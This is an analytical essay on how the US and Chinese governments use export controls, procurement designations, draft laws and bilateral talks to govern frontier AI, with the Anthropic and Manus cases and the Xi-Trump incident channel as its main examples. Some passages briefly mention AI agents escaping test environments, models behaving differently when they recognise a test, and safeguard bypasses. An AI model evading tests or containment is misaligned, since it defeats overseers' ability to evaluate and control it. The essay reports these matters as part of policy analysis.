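Trump's order ruled out a power to stop a model, but Congress could create one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals on frontier AI from members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In August, Nolan reports, Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", a direct criticism of the NSA's role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican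 backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, which could cover a break-in by escaped agents. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

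## How each government has used exceptional powers over AI

Congress has not given any American regulator the power to block a dangerous model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export law to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for everyone. In securitization theory, security talk matters most when it makes exceptional measures like this one possible. The two governments have used such measures on chips, models, suppliers and the sale of technology abroad.

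### American limits on advanced chips

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send controlled items to certain countries, and the bureau can refuse to grant one. The main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The stated threat is that China would use advanced AI chips to modernise its armed forces and extend surveillance.

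The first US rule limiting sales of advanced chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The Biden administration tightened the limits a year later, and in January 2025 it published a framework for rationing chips across much of the world. The Trump administration dropped that framework in May 2025. It also agreed to let Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, an arrangement that is hard to explain if the sales threatened American security.

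The limits still let a Chinese company rent time in a data centre abroad on one of Nvidia's best processors, which it couldn't legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before it has dealt with public comments. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, names them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

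The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* connects it to a scandal at Nvidia. House Democrats want records that might show whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore. The timing was diplomatically awkward because Trump was preparing for talks with Xi, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

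These controls restrict sales based on the buyer's country, regardless of what the buyer plans to train. An American developer can buy enough chips to build a model that finds thousands of software flaws, while a Chinese hospital may be refused the chips for a diagnostic tool. The controls can therefore reduce catastrophic risk only indirectly, by delaying Chinese models.

### The directive that took two Anthropic models offline

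Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By 13 June the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using either. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The Mythos models are unusually good at hacking, so the apparent danger was that foreign attackers would use them.

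Anthropic called the instruction an export control directive and complained that the government had given no specific details of its concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers, according to Day's *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI* (2026). The company probably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship.

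American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This may be why the directive covered foreigners as well as foreign countries. The regulations also let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Anthropic's description fits that procedure.

The restriction didn't last. On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had given permission and that Anthropic was expected to reactivate both models.

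This is the strongest case so far against the claim that Washington always puts competition ahead of catastrophic risk. Officials used a binding power on a leading American developer, reportedly because its safeguards against misuse had failed, and the developer lost access to its customers for more than two weeks. About ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but it left export law unchanged, so the government could still compel a company to act.

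Several details weaken the government's case. The directive allowed Americans to keep using the models, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one. The government did not tell Anthropic what was wrong, which would make a safety flaw harder to fix. The Pentagon was also already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Combs (2026) reported in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* that the restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts.

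The punishment theory is plausible but doesn't explain why the Commerce Department relented within three weeks while the Pentagon kept its own measure against the company in place. The directive briefly reduced the risk of misuse, because nobody could exploit the bypass while the models were off. That reduction lasted only if Anthropic repaired the safeguards before switching the models back on.

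The episode also bears on the audience, the weak point of securitization theory. Officials did not need to persuade anyone in June 2026, because Congress had given them the power eight years earlier. If Congress was the enabling audience, it consented long before anyone had built the models in question.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and those of its contractors.

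The Pentagon used two procurement laws. One is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed amid worries about foreign suppliers such as the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product the government buys. The other applies only to military purchases and covers sabotage by "an adversary". Neither law obviously applied to an American company that openly stated which uses it objected to.

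The government argues that a supplier that can alter or limit a model has some control over a weapon, and might interfere with it during an operation, whatever the supplier's motives. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a sympathetic account, describes the central point as the Pentagon's right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. NSPM-11 later addressed the same concern through a contract clause.

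Anthropic replies that this reasoning would cover almost any contractor. After a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September 2026, the company argued in its petition for a rehearing that the majority's rule "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says the defense secretary did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

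Courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that the designation under one of the laws was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Judge Henderson dissented.

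The California ruling was about the government's motive, while the Washington ruling was mainly about whether the risk was real, so they conflict less than they appear to. A supplier's influence over its model may be a real risk, and officials may still have acted because the supplier criticised them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the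 full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, however, and the court grants very few such requests. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

It is hard to see how the designation reduced catastrophic risk. It may have made the armed forces less dependent on one company, and a model that changes without warning in wartime could cause serious accidents. But a developer needs to be able to change its models to correct one that has started deceiving its users. The news site Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the dispute. Trump's executive order made the NSA responsible for judging which models have dangerous hacking abilities, which it can't do without access to them.

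### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets the ministries write the catalogue, and they have revised it several times since 2001. In the previous revision, in July 2025, they added battery-making technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those technologies.

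The table lists the main AI provisions. It draws on the commerce ministry's answers to the press and on *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from the magazine 南风窗.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
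| Licence required | AI-assisted search for software flaws; models trained on "important data"; models that pass any one of three thresholds (10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best); other high-performing agents; some chip design |
| Automatic licence | Publishing AI technology as open source; data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; making chips abroad; joint research |
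| Outside the rules | Access through apps, websites or programming interfaces; light versions that run on a user's device; technology that is already public |

An agent counts as high-performing if, for example, it can break a task into at least 20 steps or choose among 200 outside tools, at set levels of accuracy. Biden's 2023 order used the figure of 10²⁶ operations to decide which American developers had to report to the government.

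The catalogue is still a draft. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 15 November. But the draft took effect in part immediately, and until the ministries issue the final version, a company must register before it exports any of the listed technologies. Exporting includes selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of its owner to a foreigner.

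The official reasons for the controls include dangers that China's binding AI rules had left out. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that attackers could use AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that in the hands of "non-state actors" it could harm both national security and the common security of humanity, according to Xinhua. The spokesperson added that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The ministry also proposed banning exports of technology for working with pathogens, citing biosecurity and human health.

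State media gave more weight to protecting Chinese technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor, who says the catalogue can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also describes the draft as part of Beijing's competition with Washington. The social media account 玉渊谭天, which has links to the state broadcaster, lists the priorities in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* as data security, sensitive uses and computing hardware, none of which measures how much harm a model could do.

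The treatment of open-source models supports the same conclusion. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 expects the open versions to escape the controls because they are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above that threshold but is closed, so it would need a licence. This is backwards for safety, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. While the draft was open for comment, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, became available for download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

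玉渊谭天 defends this openness by arguing that public weights let researchers around the world find flaws and build safety tools. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer. That is true, and public access helps with flaws that someone can patch. It helps less when a model is good at attacking software, because attackers get the model on the same day as the researchers.

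So far the registration duty has been light. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, and 玉渊谭天 report that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, registered and then went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week. The draft would make it harder for a foreign criminal to buy a specialised Chinese hacking tool, but it would not restrict transfers of the same tool within China.

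### Beijing's ban on the sale of Manus

The closest Chinese counterpart to the American actions against Anthropic involved Manus, a company whose AI agent attracted wide attention in early 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and within two weeks several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation.

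In April 2026 the office under China's economic planning agency that reviews foreign investments on security grounds prohibited the purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and become independent again. 荣 thinks the case gave a strong push to the October draft, which requires registration when control of a technology's owner passes abroad.

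The ban was far more drastic than anything in the draft, because it reversed a deal between an American buyer and a company that had already moved to Singapore. It had no apparent connection to catastrophic risk. Meta wanted the technology for its own products, and Beijing was evidently concerned that a company could develop technology in China, move abroad and sell it to a large American company.

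### Who can overrule the officials

Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, won one ruling and lost another, and could read the judges' reasons in both. A dissenting judge put her objections on the record, and the company's petition was public within a day. Manus had no such recourse because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security reviewers' decisions final, and the 2025 white paper describes the Party's leadership over national security as absolute. A Chinese company can still appeal privately to officials, but outsiders cannot find out how often this works.

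American courts are a weaker check on export controls, though. The 2018 export law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary public comment and judicial review, so a company challenging one usually has to argue that it was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers. Neither the chip rules nor the June directive has received as much scrutiny as the Pentagon's designation. Congress can provide some oversight by demanding records, as House Democrats are doing over the Singapore investigation.

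Chinese companies had more warning of the October draft than Anthropic had of the June directive. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year and discussed it with leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries changed several technical limits as the industry advanced and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Such consultation probably produces better-designed rules, but it gives a voice mainly to the firms being regulated. Nobody seems to have represented the people a dangerous model might hurt, and the ministries that asked for comments will decide how to respond to those comments.

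The two countries differ in practice in what happens after the government has decided. In the United States, a company can publish its side, sue, and keep selling to everyone else while it waits. Court review is slow, however, and Anthropic has been a designated risk for most of 2026. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on security.

### Whether export limits slow the spread of danger

Supporters of chip controls argue that, whatever the motive behind them, the controls give defenders more time to prepare. Chips are harder to copy than software, and a developer without enough of them will take longer to reach a given level of hacking or biological ability. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Chip limits probably account for some of that gap, though nobody can say how much. If defenders spend those eight months patching hospital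 and power grid systems, a Chinese model that anyone can download will do less harm when it is released.

This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on American officials caring about catastrophic risk. But eight months helps only if someone uses it, and the November rule doesn't address patching. The benefit also ends once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, because a licence requirement in Malaysia can't bring them back.

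Chip limits also have drawbacks for safety. In September, they gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss Amodei's call for a slowdown. They make China less likely to cooperate on an agreement to slow down, though they might give Washington something to trade for that cooperation.

Critics who call the safety benefit a by-product of rivalry better explain why each government limits its controls where it does. Washington relaxed chip limits when Nvidia's sales brought in revenue. Beijing has barely restricted open-source models, since their spread helps Chinese companies win users abroad. The Action Plan encourages American open models for much the same reason. Neither government restricts published weights much, even though they are the easiest way for a dangerous ability to cross a border and both governments have export powers that might cover them.

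Unintended safety benefits can still save lives, but officials will keep them only as long as the rivalry calls for it. A trade deal or a change in the market could remove them without anyone asking what harm they had been preventing. The June directive is the only case in which a government used export law against its own country's leading models because of how people might misuse them, and it lasted less than three weeks.

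## The talks on AI between Xi and Trump in 2026

Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they discussed AI each time. If both governments saw AI only as a contest, they would have little reason to agree on shared dangers. In November 2024, Xi and Biden had agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point.

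### Beijing in May

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that both sides praised the meeting and signalled that they wanted another. According to Asia Society, however, the channel did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

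Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese side announced a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which does not by itself commit either side to anything beyond talking. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Chinese scholars gave the AI agreement more weight. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the meeting made the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic.

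### Washington in September

The talks began shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, expected the first official meeting of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Instead, AI shared the agenda with trade at economic talks in New York on 20 September, where Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Xinhua mentioned the AI discussion only in the last sentence of *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days after the talks, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the discussion the two sides' first AI dialogue and described it as part of the existing system for trade consultations, according to Securities Times.

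The officials who negotiate tariffs also run the AI dialogue, which has met at least once. The trade teams meet often (New York was their eighth round), so they can add AI to the agenda without a separate invitation. But a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks too. The Treasury has some connection to AI security, since Trump's June order gave it a part in measuring models' hacking ability. He Lifeng's job is mainly economic, and neither government has named the technical experts who would have to judge whether a model is out of control.

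On 26 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the leaders' agreement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published its own account, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), says the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". It adds that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Xinhua confirms the dialogue, the November date and the channel, but calls the technology AI throughout and does not report any agreement about the name.

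The disagreement over the name makes Trump's remarks harder to interpret. Arguments about human extinction are mostly about superintelligence as researchers use the word, while the White House applies it to all AI, including chatbots already on sale. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both strongly interested in it, but he did not define the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He may have meant machines that outthink humanity or the AI business, though his other remarks suggest he meant the business. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

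The incident channel is the most concrete result of the three meetings. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had pushed for it in New York and that some observers compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent counted runaway AI agents among the main risks it should cover, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). This went further than Trump's two June directives, neither of which names loss of control as a danger to the public. But the two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or what one side must tell the other. The Chinese commentator 王智远, in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), sees the main dispute as who decides when an incident seriously threatens national security, and whether one side can set that threshold alone.

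王智远 also connects the channel to a near miss that CNN had reported on 18 September. During the conflict with Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realized the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing of the matter. Neither government has linked the case to the channel, and the only evidence for a connection is the timing. The channel might not have helped, because the Americans believed the report and would have had no reason to announce an AI incident. It could have helped if Beijing had noticed the aircraft and asked about them.

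CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might suit a case like the cargo ship's better.

### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he also wanted a direct way for them to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer version of the same report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert,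 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on AI chips. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is weak evidence for such an important phrase, and neither government seems to have published a definition of the guardrails.

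The next day Bessent announced a second result on American television. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him using both this narrow phrase and a broader one, "any military decisions". The broader version would cover a drone choosing one target, while the narrow version might cover only the launch of an offensive.

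*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the official Chinese account, mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In this account, Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Beijing may have agreed to Bessent's point, which fits China's stated position on military AI, and preferred not to publicise it. But Chinese officials have not confirmed it, so it remains an American report of the conversation.

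| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI dialogue" on risks and benefits | One discussion, during trade talks on 20 September |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents", with prompt alerts | For AI-related incidents | Agreed in principle, with no public definition or staff |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not reported in September; Xinhua attributes it to Trump in November | American usage |
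| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported by the press | Not in the official account | No published text |
| Humans in military decisions | Announced by Bessent | Not in the official account | No published text |

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. Neither appears to have reported a separate session by early December, though their officials may have discussed AI around the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

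### One wants rules for the world, the other doesn't

In Shenzhen, Trump also warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Michael Kratsios, a Trump official, had already written after the September deal that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

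China has been proposing global rules for AI since 2023. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of that year, a position paper on military AI and an action plan of July 2025 all give the United Nations a large role. Beijing wants states, especially the major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently and keep it under human control, with rules agreed at the UN.

According to Sputnik's Chinese service, a foreign reporter asked whether China was changing its position, since it had supported broad multilateral rules, including ethical guidelines, while the September deal looked like the narrower American approach of warnings between two governments. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that the UN should remain the main channel, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the government dialogue. Anadolu Agency put the second point in its headline,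 *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xinhua adds that he presented the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". So for Beijing the AI talks partly serve the wider relationship, and they don't replace its global proposals.

Xi speaks about the danger of AI more strongly and consistently than Trump, but this does not show that he takes it more seriously. China risks little by calling for rules at the UN while the United States is certain to refuse them, and the call wins favour with developing countries. Trump's government rejects global rules, but it proposed the one mechanism that might help in the first hours after an accident.

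### What unofficial participants think is feasible

Scholars and former officials from both countries kept talking during periods when their governments did not. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings "Track 2" and official ones "Track 1". Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side also published three reports on terminology, which are useful because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

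In June, CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), which contains its team's proposals for the government talks. Xiao Qian warns that AI makes it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack, so governments may mistake a system failure for a hostile act. She wants exchanges on safety testing and a channel for major incidents. Sun Chenghao would rather extend the 2024 nuclear understanding than open detailed military talks. He suggests bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and later covering other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, partly because AI might be useful there, so the two sides would need to agree on red lines for its use.

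Qi Haotian of Peking University gives the most detailed plan for an incident channel, in the Chinese edition. Qi thinks the channel should only establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, how far it extends and whether it is still spreading, and leave blame for later. Each side would send a short standard message with the time of the event, the sectors it affected, a first estimate of who or what caused it, any signs of disguise and the steps taken to contain it. The two governments could then use the channel before anyone has the full facts, but they would have to admit uncertainty to a rival during a crisis, which would be hard.

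American specialists have made similarly modest proposals. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, including how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that contain them. Laboratories in both countries need to know how to do the latter after the summer's escapes. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a template for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. Chan thought a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders were feasible in the near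 term.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, models its proposal on the two armed forces' regular talks on safety at sea. It argues that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and of practical use to both sides. The AI dialogue has a fairly narrow scope so far, but it has no published timetable beyond a November round that was either missed or not reported.

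### Why the two governments agreed

Fear of losing control of AI would explain why Bessent talked about runaway agents, why Xi repeatedly spoke of human control, and why the two countries planned to exchange testing methods. It doesn't explain Trump's position well, because he is reluctant to add guardrails. American interest in the problem seems to come more from officials such as Bessent than from Trump.

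Fear that others will misuse AI has broader support in published statements. Chen Yixin's list of risks and Trump's June order both include AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a Chinese expert named Teng, quoted by China Daily, wants to limit cooperation to shared risks such as cybercrime and attacks by non-state groups. Yet nothing the leaders announced deals with criminals or terrorists. Bessent also treated cyberattacks as a reason to compete with China, saying after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in such attacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

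Bessent gave a simpler reason in his speech, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This fits the incident channel best, but it is weaker evidence of the two governments' priorities than it seems, because even governments that cared only about winning would want to avoid an accidental war. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on competing for decades.

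The sceptical explanation is that the talks require neither government to give anything up. No laboratory in either country has to change what it does because of them, and 王智远 reports that Greer kept chip controls off the agenda. Both leaders wanted a friendly summit, with a trade truce due to expire on 10 January. Washington may also gain information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said that safety talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, so even a government interested only in the AI race has a reason to hold them.

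The sceptics are right about what the two governments have accepted so far. The difficulties would begin with the first real alert. If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test, Washington would have to tell its main rival about a weakness in one of its best laboratories. If a Chinese model escaped, officials trained to protect the Party's authority would have to inform a foreign government, perhaps before their own public. Neither government has said which incidents would oblige it to alert the other.
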